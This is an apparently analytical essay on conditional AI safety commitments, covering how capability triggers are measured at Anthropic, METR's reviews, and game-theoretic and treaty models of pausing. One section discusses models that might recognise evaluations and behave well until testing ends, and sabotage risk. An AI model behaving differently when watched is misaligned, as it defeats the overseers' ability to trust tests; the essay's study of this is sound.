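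Karnofsky foresaw in 2024 that harder tests would have to replace the easy ones, but his sketch did not resolve the problem that the harder tests may be too slow. By the time a trial produces a good result, the developer may already have replaced the model it tested. A finding that the old model helps novices a great deal is still useful, because the new one probably does too, but a finding that it helps them little is much less useful.

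Anthropic responded by applying the stricter safeguards without waiting for proof, as it had done since May 2025. This worked because it could add the safeguards, mainly filters that block dangerous requests and answers, at what it reported was a reasonable cost. Its uncertainty was a bigger problem outside the company, because it left Anthropic with a weak case for asking others to act. A company can install a filter on suspicion, but it will want much better evidence before it pauses its work, and rivals will want even better evidence before they pause because of that company's test.

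### When is AI research going twice as fast?

The trigger for automated AI research has been no easier to judge. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, agreed that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic had adequately supported the claim. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* noted, among other problems, that surveys of Anthropic's staff were hard to calibrate.

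By July, Anthropic's trigger was partly numerical. Under version 3.4 of its policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate, and automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. The earlier rate is the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, or the rate it would expect now without such help, whichever is higher.

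This is hard to measure, although it looks much more precise than "significantly enabling a non-expert", a phrase from one of Google's early triggers. Nobody can observe how fast progress would be now without help from AI. Evaluators must also separate the contribution of AI from that of extra staff and computing power, and choose which models to count. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces a series of estimates from the autumn of 2026. One of Anthropic's reports on a new model put the speedup at 1.5 or more, and a later one implied about 1.7. Including the company's unreleased models raised the figure to about 1.9.

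METR spent months examining the company's internal data and estimated a speedup of roughly 2, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. The trigger is in the middle of that range, so METR could not say with confidence whether the company had crossed it, despite having a level of access to an AI company that few outside evaluators have ever had.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted from the public report most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from speeding up other developers. Even the evaluators could interpret much of what they saw in several ways.

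They also disagreed about the recent past. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. As Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, recounts, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version of the company's report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward the view that the models had not crossed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's public findings in November and concluded that the company had crossed the threshold by then. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

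The choice of what to double matters at least as much as how it is measured. Anthropic's policy distinguishes doubling progress from doubling researchers' productivity, and Cotra's arithmetic shows how much they differ. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that progress means an 81-fold gain in one year. If computing power still only triples, efficiency must grow 27-fold, which would ordinarily take three years. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so their labor is only one input to efficiency gains. If the two inputs matter equally, making those gains three times as fast takes nine times as much effective labor.

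Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimated that labor had to speed up between four and nine times to double progress at the start, and perhaps ten times to keep it doubled as new ideas became harder to find. Staff at Anthropic informally reported a speedup of about twelve times. These figures depend on a very simple model. If they are even roughly right, a trigger worded as "AI doubles our researchers' output" would have fired long before the one Anthropic wrote, though the two could be mistaken for the same promise in a press release.

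On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

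Counting expectations toward a trigger lets a company act before waiting for observed results uses up the safety margin. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. But a forecast is much easier to adjust than a measurement, and outsiders haven't seen the forecasts behind this trigger. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects. Anthropic used its discretion to declare the threshold met early, but it could also have waited under the same wording.

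Measurement is unlikely to get easier soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### When the model can influence the test

When a trigger concerns misaligned AI, evaluators may not be able to assume, as they usually can, that what they are measuring isn't trying to mislead them. Anthropic's version covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomy and subterfuge. They must also plausibly be able to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A system like that might recognize a test and behave well until it was over. In its August report, Anthropic says one limitation of its case is that its models may be aware of evaluations more often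 than it believes.

In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or to training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

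The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. The internal version included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their agreement that the risk was low therefore offers little reassurance about the trigger. If safety depends on what models can't yet do, it will weaken as they improve, and the tests may not show when that has happened.

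### Were the old triggers crossed years ago?

Some people who want a pause now apply if-then commitments retroactively. They ask what a cautious person would have written in 2020, and suggest that developers would have promised to pause if an AI system seemed to deceive people or pretended to share its makers' goals. AI models have since done such things, or come close. They argue that developers who would have accepted those terms in 2020 should honor them today, and pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the developers have put them in place. In their view, it doesn't matter much whether a model strictly met the trigger, because developers should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous.

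The obvious objection is that these would have been bad triggers. A model that deceives a tester in an experiment may be far too weak to do serious harm, so deception alone doesn't satisfy Karnofsky's first two criteria. Anthropic's current trigger for misaligned AI also depends on how much people rely on the system, what it has access to and whether it could carry out serious sabotage. Another problem is that nobody signed these promises in 2020, and anyone writing them today can select milestones they know AI has passed. Someone writing in 2020 might have picked several that AI still hasn't reached.

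This reply is right about most individual triggers, but if a company can use it at any time, it could drop its triggers one after another. Every trigger looks somewhat crude once a model has crossed it and no disaster has followed. That is weak evidence against the trigger, because a trigger with a safety margin is supposed to fire before anything bad can happen.

In 2024, while models still fell well short of the biological tripwire, Karnofsky explained why the quick tests would stop being informative. A company that moves to harder tests for that reason isn't making excuses, but one that discovers the flaw only after its own model has crossed the tripwire deserves less trust, even if the flaw is real.

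A rule to pause whenever a system looks potentially dangerous would have stopped AI development by 2025, because the leading models have looked potentially dangerous in biology since at least then. No available test can rule out the danger, so the rule would also give no clear point at which to resume. That may be the right policy, but it amounts to an immediate pause and lacks the appeal that if-then commitments have for sceptics.

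### What an uncertain threshold does to cooperation

The uncertainty is a problem for evaluators. It may also make the parties less willing to cooperate, according to experiments that the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg designed with climate change in mind. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they put people in groups of ten and gave each person 20 chips that they could contribute to a common pool. Ten of the chips cost €0.10 each to contribute and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. The players could propose a target and pledge contributions beforehand, but their pledges were not binding.

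In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, most groups that knew the threshold reached it. Groups still cooperated when the size of the loss was uncertain. But when players knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely, groups typically gave so little that the loss was almost certain.

The payoffs explain why. If the group knows the threshold is 150 and is about to reach it exactly, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but loses €15, so nobody wants to hold back. With the uncertain threshold, each chip above 100 reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 including the payment from the pool, but the chip costs €1. Each player therefore does better by holding back, even though the chip is worth €2 to the group and all ten would be better off if everyone contributed everything.

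In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found a dividing line between narrow ranges, where groups often avoided the loss, and wide ones, where they almost never did. The same arithmetic suggests why. If the threshold were somewhere between 145 and 155, each chip in that range would remove a tenth of the danger. That is worth €1.50 to the player who contributes the chip, enough to justify its cost. Better science could therefore improve cooperation a great deal, but only if it made the uncertainty small enough.

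Part of this applies fairly directly to AI. If nobody knows where the danger begins, each developer can tell itself that one more training run will barely change the odds, and it may be right. The finding about the size of the loss is mildly encouraging, because people who disagree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be might still cooperate if they agreed on where the danger began. They don't yet agree on that, and a range from 1.3 to 3 around a trigger of 2 is fairly wide.

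The comparison also understates how hard it would be for AI developers to cooperate. All ten players had the same stakes, knew for certain that a threshold existed, and could not gain an advantage over the others by crossing it first. A developer that continues past the trigger may gain a commanding lead, and may not believe in the danger at all. On the other hand, only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier than among ten strangers in a laboratory.

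Parties can also agree on a sharp line, such as a computation limit, even when it is unclear exactly where the danger begins. An agreed line makes a breach easier to see, but the experiments give some reason to doubt that this is enough without a penalty. Players who faced the uncertain threshold could have agreed to contribute all 200 chips, a clear target that would have made them safe. They were still tempted to hold back, because falling slightly short raised the danger only slightly, and they had no way to punish anyone who did it.

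## Is agreement easier to reach before the evidence arrives?

Barrett and Dannenberg's players cooperated badly because they did not know where the danger began. But an older argument holds that people can agree more easily when they don't know whether a rule will favor them. They have no reason to bias it toward themselves, so they may settle on a fair one. Card players, for example, find it easier to agree on the rules before the deal than after.

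The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan made this argument about constitutions in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). They used the term "veil of uncertainty" to describe real people's inability to predict how a rule will affect them over its lifetime. The prediction is harder the longer the rule will last and the more cases it covers. In John Rawls's more famous thought experiment, the veil of ignorance, people choose principles of justice without even knowing who they are.

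The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to environmental treaties. *Learning and international environmental agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008) summarizes the debate. Young thought that countries would agree more easily before they knew which of them would win or lose, because that knowledge hardens negotiating positions. The economist Richard Cooper, writing about international cooperation on public health, thought instead that countries agree to solve a common problem only after they have largely resolved the uncertainty about it. Both can be right, because uncertainty about who will lose makes agreement easier, while uncertainty about whether there is a problem makes it harder.

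### Do AI leaders know who would lose?

Young's argument applies to AI only if the parties are unsure how a pause would affect their own position, and most of them can already make a good guess. If American companies lead by around seven months, as Finke estimates, a worldwide freeze would preserve that lead, and both governments can see that. A company whose business depends on publishing its weights knows that a scheme like coordinated pausing would hurt it more than its rivals.

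The veil is thicker among the few leading companies, because none of them can be sure which will be the first to build a model that crosses a given trigger. Each might therefore accept a rule that stops whichever company gets there first. A company just behind them has less reason to accept it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post from February 2026, Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee, argued that a pause backed by regulation is more likely if the other developers don't feel on track to win without one. He thought the leader in a race could most credibly offer a draw. If he is right, agreement depends on the followers knowing that they are behind, which is nearly the opposite of the uncertainty a veil requires.

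If developers lost control of an AI system, the damage would probably not spare the country or company that built it. But even if the parties share that danger equally, some may lose more than others from a pause, and they can estimate those losses fairly well.

### Treaties signed before and after the news

Economists have built models to test whether countries should negotiate before or after they learn how much climate change will hurt them. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Na and Shin, 1998), the earliest such model that Kolstad and Ulph know of, describes three countries that expect the same benefit from polluting. They know the total benefit but not how it will be divided among them. Each country decides whether to join an agreement and then how much to emit. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

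All three countries join if they must make both decisions before they learn how the benefits will be distributed. If they learn first, either two cooperate or none do. Na and Shin explain that similar countries form coalitions more easily, and that countries are more similar before they learn the distribution than after. On this account, better science can make everyone worse off by revealing the countries' differences before they decide.

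The result depends on how many countries the model includes. Kolstad and Ulph point out that no more than three countries ever join an agreement in models built this way, however many there are, so Na and Shin could get full participation only because they assumed there were three. Fujita, in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, extended the model to any number of countries and found that the timing of negotiations made no significant difference.

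Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, also looked at uncertainty about the problem itself rather than about who gains. He and Ulph later studied a case in which the harm is the same for every country but nobody yet knows how large it is. Young's argument doesn't apply here because there are no hidden winners and losers, but learning the size of the harm early still turns out to be bad.

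In their model, each country either pollutes or abates. When a country pollutes, it gains 1 and every country loses γ, which is less than 1 but more than 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of countries. A country acting alone therefore always pollutes, although all of them would be better off if none did. A group of *n* members abates only if *n*γ is at least 1. The stable agreement is the smallest group that meets this condition, because if any member left, the rest would pollute too. In a larger group, a member could leave and the others would keep abating.

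Suppose each of ten countries can earn $100 million by emitting one unit of pollution, and each unit costs every country either $15 million or $55 million, with equal probability. If all ten pollute, their expected combined net loss is $2.5 billion, and if all ten abate, it is zero. The outcome depends on when the countries learn which cost is correct.

| When countries learn the harm | Members of the stable agreement | Expected combined loss | Share of the possible gain achieved |
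|---|---|---|---|
| After they have polluted or abated | 3 | $1.75 billion | 30 percent |
| Before they decide whether to join | 7 if the harm is low, 2 if it is high | $1.88 billion | 25 percent |
| After joining, but before they act | 2 | $2.05 billion | 18 percent |

When countries learn how severe the harm is before deciding whether to join, average membership rises from 3 to 4.5, but the large agreement forms when the harm is low, which is when the agreement matters least. When the harm is high, two countries are enough to make abatement worthwhile, so the other eight stay out and leave the abatement to them.

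An if-then commitment, signed early but acted on only if the evidence is bad, most resembles the last row, which in the example is the worst agreement of the three. Only two countries join, and even they pollute if the harm turns out low. A third country would gain nothing by joining, because it expects the other two to act if the harm turns out high. So the models give some support to signing early, but in them an agreement does better if its members also act early, before they know whether they need to.

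The numbers in the table do not carry over to AI. Even the best agreement there achieves less than a third of what full cooperation would, largely because each of the ten identical countries can rely on the others to act. But AI has only a few frontier developers, and each may reasonably think that the others would not pause without it.

### When waiting does no harm

Kolstad and Ulph's result has an exception that suits if-then commitments rather well. If the harm is very likely to be low, a second agreement becomes stable, in which many countries join before the news arrives and cut pollution whatever the news is. In the example, this requires a 90 percent chance of low harm, and seven countries join. They stay because if one left, the rest would pollute in the likely case that the harm is low. This looks like the coalition of sceptics that Karnofsky hoped for, except that its members would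 restrain themselves even if the sceptics proved right. The two-country agreement also remains stable, and the model does not determine which of the two the countries would reach. Kolstad and Ulph regard the larger one as an unlikely case.

Payments between countries can also change the result. Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in another paper called *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, found it intriguing that learning can do harm when the world was spending more and more on climate research. They proposed transfers from countries that find they have gained to those that find they have lost, which reduce the harm and may even make learning helpful. They have also argued that learning does harm only in exceptional conditions. For AI, such transfers might mean giving lagging states access to the leaders' models in return for pausing.

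The most relevant variation may be one in which the parties' own conduct affects the danger. Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel (2014), in *International environmental agreements under endogenous uncertainty*, studied treaties when damage from pollution may suddenly become much worse. They found that this kind of uncertainty can increase participation and may even sustain full cooperation, which was impossible in their model without it. AI developers' conduct probably affects the danger too, since each more capable model may bring the dangerous one closer. A developer that believes this has its own reason to hold back. But developers don't all believe it, whereas the countries in these models all accept the same odds.

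These results don't show whether the members would keep their word. Economists in this literature call an agreement "self-enforcing" when each country is content with its decision to join or stay out. Kolstad and Ulph then assume that the members choose their emissions collectively, to maximize their joint benefit, and that every member carries out the decision. Na and Shin's model and Kolstad's use the same two steps of joining and then emitting.

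That assumption matters a great deal in the example. When the harm is high, abating costs each of the two members $100 million and saves it only $55 million, so a member that could pollute while its partner abated would be $45 million better off. Because the models rule this out, they can explain who signs an agreement but not who defects from it.

### Why a lasting agreement is harder to negotiate

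Political scientists have paid more attention to compliance than to how states reach agreements. Many of them argued in the 1980s that states can cooperate without a world government if they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other's cheating later. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepted this but pointed out that states must first choose an agreement, and that expecting to deal with each other for a long time makes choosing one harder.

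Fearon's model has two phases. Two states first hold out for different versions of a deal, each waiting for the other to give in and losing the benefits of cooperation meanwhile. Once one of them concedes, they carry out the deal, and each can gain for a while by cheating. If one cheats, cooperation ends for good. The deal holds if, for both states,

> *r*Δ ≤ ln [(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *v*)]

Here *r* is the rate at which the state discounts the future, Δ is the time its partner takes to detect and respond to cheating, *a* is the yearly gain from cheating, *c* is the yearly loss when cooperation breaks down, and *v* is the deal's yearly value to the state. Patience and quick detection make a deal easier to keep, and a larger gain from cheating makes it harder. For example, with *r* at 10 percent, *c* at 1 and *v* at 0.5, the deal can survive a delay of almost seven years if cheating gains the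 state 2 a year, but only about nine months if it gains 20.

Patience has the opposite effect on the first phase. A state that expects to live under the deal for decades gains more from getting the better version and loses relatively little by waiting another year. In one of Fearon's examples, two states that discount the future by 10 percent a year have about a 63 percent chance of agreeing within a year, and the average delay is one year. By the same formula, halving the discount rate doubles the delay, and a rate of 1 percent makes it ten years. These figures describe the model's least efficient outcome, and states may settle sooner. The model also allows only two possible deals, and Fearon concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when there are more.

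This conflicts with the veil of uncertainty. Brennan and Buchanan expected a long-lasting rule to be easier to agree on because nobody can foresee whom it will favor, while Fearon expected it to be harder because everyone will live with the terms for so long. The difference is that Fearon's states know which terms suit them, and AI developers seem closer to that case. A leader would prefer a pause that keeps everyone at their current level, a follower would prefer one that starts after it has caught up, and both can know this without forecasting the next decade.

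Fearon interprets the early Cold War this way. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, argued against giving up the arms race for little in return, because he believed the Soviet economy could not sustain it indefinitely. The race was costly, but he thought the Soviets would have to give in first. A government that believes it is winning the AI race could reason the same way.

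Deadlines sometimes speed up agreement. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, the parties made their key concessions only when the American president's authority to negotiate was about to expire. In the Uruguay Round, they let such deadlines pass three times. Fearon's model also predicts faster agreement when the gains from cooperating will last only a short time. If the aim is to get signatures quickly, this favors a short, renewable pause over one that lasts until AI is safe.

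### When signing costs nothing

But Fearon also concluded that states have no reason to bargain hard over an agreement's terms if they expect that nobody could enforce it, which is awkward for supporters of early commitments. They may not negotiate at all, or they may sign something vague for political purposes. Dulles, for instance, cared more about using arms control talks to win over public opinion than about reaching an agreement. The parties bargained seriously when they could check compliance. Each side could easily detect atmospheric nuclear tests, which the 1963 treaty banned, and reconnaissance satellites later let them count missile launchers.

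A promise may be easy to get because the signatories can't see whom it will hurt, or because they don't expect it to hurt anyone. The second explanation fits the Seoul commitments better, since companies that set their own thresholds have little to bargain over. Because the commitments are vague, their sixteen signatures are weak evidence that early agreement on a binding pause would be easy. The vagueness doesn't prove bad faith, since nobody knew in May 2024 where the thresholds should be.

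A good record of compliance wouldn't prove much either. By the mid-1990s, many scholars had noticed that states generally keep their treaties with little enforcement, and inferred that enforcement mattered less than people thought. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted most of the facts but rejected the inference. They argued that states often comply because of the way they write the treaties. If states commit only to what they expect to be able to enforce, a treaty that requires little will have an excellent record. The right comparison is with what the states would have done without the treaty. American and Soviet arms agreements, for example, did not dramatically alter either side's arms policies.

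Fearon agreed about the selection effect but doubted that enforcement was the main obstacle to deeper agreements. If it were, he reasoned, leaders would know they were missing out on large benefits and would be working to improve monitoring. But in the 1950s, many American officials were more interested in winning the arms race. The same objection applies to AI, since better verification will not produce a pause if the leading parties would rather keep racing.

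The test that Downs and his colleagues proposed is also useful for companies. A company that promises safeguards it was going to build anyway can comply perfectly without making anyone safer. Evaluators should look for something the company did, or gave up, because of the promise. One candidate comes from Karnofsky, who believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to misuse for weapons advice without something very like its policy. That was a real change in behavior, although a much smaller sacrifice than a pause.

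### Did the "if" win more support?

The practical case for if-then commitments was that more people would support them than an immediate halt. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, challenged this in a comment on Karnofsky's post, concluding that "if-then commitments are dead." He wrote that about three years earlier, people worried about AI had to choose between asking governments to slow development at once and asking for conditional commitments. Most of the talent and money went to the conditional approach, which in his view failed. No country or company had really signed on, he argued, and the few companies that tried something similar came to regret it. He also wrote that political appetite for conditional regulation had been "substantially less than the appetite for direct risk regulation".

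Karnofsky replied that political support for slowing AI in any form had fallen well short of what he had hoped. He thought this counted even more heavily against demands to pause now. He had seen almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs, only in making developers report large ones. He also thought a worldwide pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point Anthropic's original policy implied, because it would have kept researchers from learning from later models while barely reducing the risk of catastrophe.

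They were partly talking about different things. Habryka explained that he used "direct regulation" to mean measures such as making developers liable for harm, as California's SB 1047 bill proposed, or the moratorium on new data centers that Senator Bernie Sanders advocated. He did not mean a pause. He conceded that much of the support for such moratoriums came from environmental worries that he considered confused. Karnofsky answered that comparing such a broad set of measures with one specific kind of commitment was much less likely to settle anything.

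What governments have adopted slightly favors Karnofsky's view. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and says that these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Habryka, however, cites the EU's law as support for his own view, because it imposes duties on developers immediately instead of waiting for a model to cross a threshold. Both readings are defensible. The practice of testing models and publishing a safety policy spread, but the promise to stop did not, and Karnofsky thinks that no regulation has come close to requiring a pause in specified circumstances. He has also observed that laws more easily require what companies already do, as Downs and his colleagues would have predicted.

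A poll could settle the matter by asking one group about an immediate pause and a similar group about a pause triggered by a specified capability, but neither man cited one. The expert survey in which 93 percent favored pausing after the discovery of dangerous capabilities can't settle it, because it doesn't show how many of those experts would have opposed an immediate pause.

Some supporters had doubts from the start. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a 2023 post, admits that a conditional pause might not be feasible even with strong evidence of danger. Karnofsky now thinks a developer is unlikely to be able to convince others that its systems are dangerous soon after it first believes so itself. Such a delay would be a problem for a plan that relies on evidence to renew political support, and it could mean that Cooper's condition for agreement is met long after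 the trigger.

### What an early signature secures

Kolstad and Ulph describe an earlier model of Ulph's. In one version, countries decide whether to join before they learn how severe the harm is, and they cannot change that decision later. In another, they can change it once they know. The second version corresponds to countries learning everything before they join, so if members can leave freely when the evidence arrives, signing early has no effect on who belongs to the agreement afterwards.

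Real commitments are somewhat harder to leave than that. Karnofsky rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could revise its policy whenever it liked, noting that he began pushing for the new version in February 2025, a year before it appeared. An early commitment also produces some things that remain after a later withdrawal, such as tests, finished safeguards and definitions that regulators have copied.

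These are good reasons to sign early, but only as a way to prepare. The pause itself depends on members staying in when they would gain by leaving. A term that deters them from leaving also gives every party a reason to fight over the rest of the text before signing, so supporters of a binding pause should expect slow negotiations and fewer signatures. Months of argument among companies or states over where to set a trigger and who would check it would be a better sign that a pause would hold than another quick list of signatories.

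## Why would a party break the commitment once the trigger is crossed?

A company or government can promise in good faith to pause, correctly foresee how events will go, and still prefer to carry on when a model crosses the trigger. Economists call this time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977) described it in government policy in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They call a policy consistent if it prescribes the best choice available in each period, taking past decisions as given and assuming that the government will go on choosing in the same way. The plan that looks best at the start often fails this test.

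One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would rather have no houses. It announces that it will never build dams there, and if people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is the government's best choice, and people who foresee this build there anyway. Patents raise a similar problem. A government promises inventors a monopoly so that they will invent, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if the government let everyone copy it.

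Much of what a company gains from promising to pause comes early, such as goodwill from regulators and staff, and perhaps a matching promise from a rival. By the time a model crosses the trigger, the company already has these benefits and most of the losses from pausing are still to come, so it has a reason to break the promise. If others expect it to do so, it may not get the benefits in the first place. In Kydland and Prescott's main example, a government can reduce unemployment only through inflation that people don't expect. People learn to expect it, so the country gets the inflation without lower unemployment. Similarly, if rivals expect a developer to race past the trigger, they will race too.

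A company is time-inconsistent if it breaks its promise to pause without having learned anything it did not expect. By contrast, a company that resumes work because new evidence shows that the danger is small may be following a sensible plan, and it could have written that condition into its promise. Outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart, since a company that wants to resume for the money has an incentive to claim that the evidence has changed.

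A government can avoid having to protect houses on a flood plain by passing a law against building there. Rival AI developers may not be bound by a similar law, but if one breaks the commitment to pause, the others can punish it by racing too. Whether that threat is enough to prevent a breach depends on how much each developer would gain by breaking the commitment first.

### A game between two developers

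Suppose two developers have promised to pause. In every period, each either pauses or races, with the following illustrative payoffs.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If the two parties face this choice only once, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If both race, each gets 1, but each would get 3 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe it as a central tenet of the case for racing, a case they reject.

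If the game continues indefinitely, each developer can threaten the other. Both pause for as long as neither has broken the promise, and after the first breach both race forever. Call the payoff from racing alone *T*, from pausing together *R* and from racing together *P*. The discount factor δ is the weight that a developer gives to a payoff one period later, so a δ close to 1 means great patience. Keeping the promise is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking it is worth *T* now and *P* in every later period, or *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). The developer keeps its promise if

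> δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With the payoffs in the table, this is 2/4, or 0.5. A developer that values the next period at least half as much as the current one will keep the commitment.

Now a model crosses the trigger by becoming able to automate AI research. Racing alone becomes much more valuable, so *T* rises from 5 to 21 while the other payoffs stay the same. The required discount factor rises to 18/20, or 0.9. A developer with a discount factor of 0.8 that judged the promise by the payoffs at signing would expect to keep it, but would break it at the trigger despite being just as patient as before.

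The required discount factor, meaning how much developers must value future payoffs for the commitment to hold, rises because the capability increases only *T*, the payoff from breaking the commitment while the other developer keeps it. If the capability made every payoff four times as large, the requirement would stay at 0.5. It would help if both developers could profit from their existing models during the pause. If that raised *R*, the payoff when both keep the commitment, from 3 to 10, the required discount factor would fall from 0.9 to 0.55.

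A "period" here is the time it takes to discover a breach and respond, so quick detection helps sustain the commitment, as it does in Fearon's bargaining model. If a company values profits a year away at 80 percent of profits today, cutting its rival's response time from a year to three months raises the company's discount factor per period from 0.8 to about 0.95, which is high enough for it to keep the promise.

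None of this works if racing alone for a single period brings a lead that nobody can ever close. The defector then gets 21 in every later period too, and the others can no longer punish it by racing. Breaking the promise is worth 21/(1 − δ) and keeping it is worth 3/(1 − δ), so a developer does better by breaking it, however patient it is. More patient developers gain more from the breach, because they give more weight to later periods.

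The victory doesn't have to be certain. If the defector has a chance *w* of winning for good, and both developers race forever if it doesn't, even an almost perfectly patient developer will defect when *w* is more than (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*). This threshold falls from one in two when *T* is 5 to one in ten when *T* is 21. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers how features built into chips could support agreements between states, similarly judges an agreement's stability by how little defecting first would raise a party's chance of winning the race.

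### What each developer believes about the danger

The game so far omits the reason for pausing. Let *q* be the probability, in any period when someone races, of a disaster that lowers each developer's payoff by 100. A developer that breaches once gains 18 but faces an expected loss of 100*q*, so it no longer benefits from breaching once *q* reaches 0.18, even if nobody would punish it.

Below that level, the threat of punishment is still necessary, but it works with less patient developers. At a *q* of 0.05, the expected payoff from racing alone falls from 21 to 16, and the payoff from racing together falls from 1 to −4. The required discount factor is therefore (16 − 3)/(16 + 4), or 0.65. In general it is 0.9 − 5*q*, so each percentage-point increase in *q* lowers it by 0.05.

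In this calculation *q* is the developer's own estimate of the danger, so two developers with the same payoffs and the same patience can reach opposite decisions from the same test results. If one puts the danger at 10 percent a period and the other at 1 percent, the first needs a discount factor of only 0.4 to keep pausing, while the second needs 0.85. Whether the pause lasts therefore depends on the less worried developer, so persuading the more worried one further achieves nothing.

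Beliefs about the danger do differ this much. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster as severe as permanently losing control. Even a 10 percent chance may not be enough to sustain a pause, because *q* is the danger in each period, not the total. If a developer expects a total danger of 10 percent, spread evenly over ten periods of racing, it faces only about 1 percent in the period when it decides whether to defect.

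A company that counts only its own profits also can't lose as much as 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 3 in every period forever is worth 30, so a disaster that destroys the company after it has collected this period's winnings loses it the remaining 27. For such a company, a single breach is worthwhile until the chance of disaster reaches about two in three. The threshold of 0.18 assumes that the people in charge also care about their own lives, or everyone else's. Even then, they may not be cautious enough. In the two-player model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players who fully account for their own share of global ruin still deploy AI too early, because they don't count the equal loss to the other player.

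The worked game is heavily simplified. It has two equally advanced developers, while in reality there are more than two frontier developers and some are ahead of others. Real developers can also cheat a little, cheat in secret, or be falsely accused of cheating. After a breach, they might forgive each other rather than race forever, which would be better for both but would weaken the original threat. In the game, a disaster is a loss of 100, but play continues afterward except in the calculation about company profits. The game also assumes that the danger is the same whether one developer races or both do, and this assumption matters a great deal.

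### Why cartels break down in booms

Economists have found a similar pattern in cartels. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, studied firms that have no contract and keep prices high only through the threat of a price war. They found that the temptation to cheat is often greater when demand is high, because a firm that undercuts the others gains from today's unusually large sales, while the punishment costs it the profits of ordinary years.

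*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), an earlier version of the paper, gives the condition for cheating. If *N* colluding firms each earn Π, a firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market and gains about (*N* − 1)Π. It cheats if this gain exceeds *K*, the future profit it would lose in the price war. Suppose three firms earn 10 each and *K* is 30. A firm would gain 20 by cheating, which is less than *K*, so the cartel holds. If a boom doubles each firm's profit to 20, the gain rises to 40, which is more than *K*, and the cartel can't continue as before.

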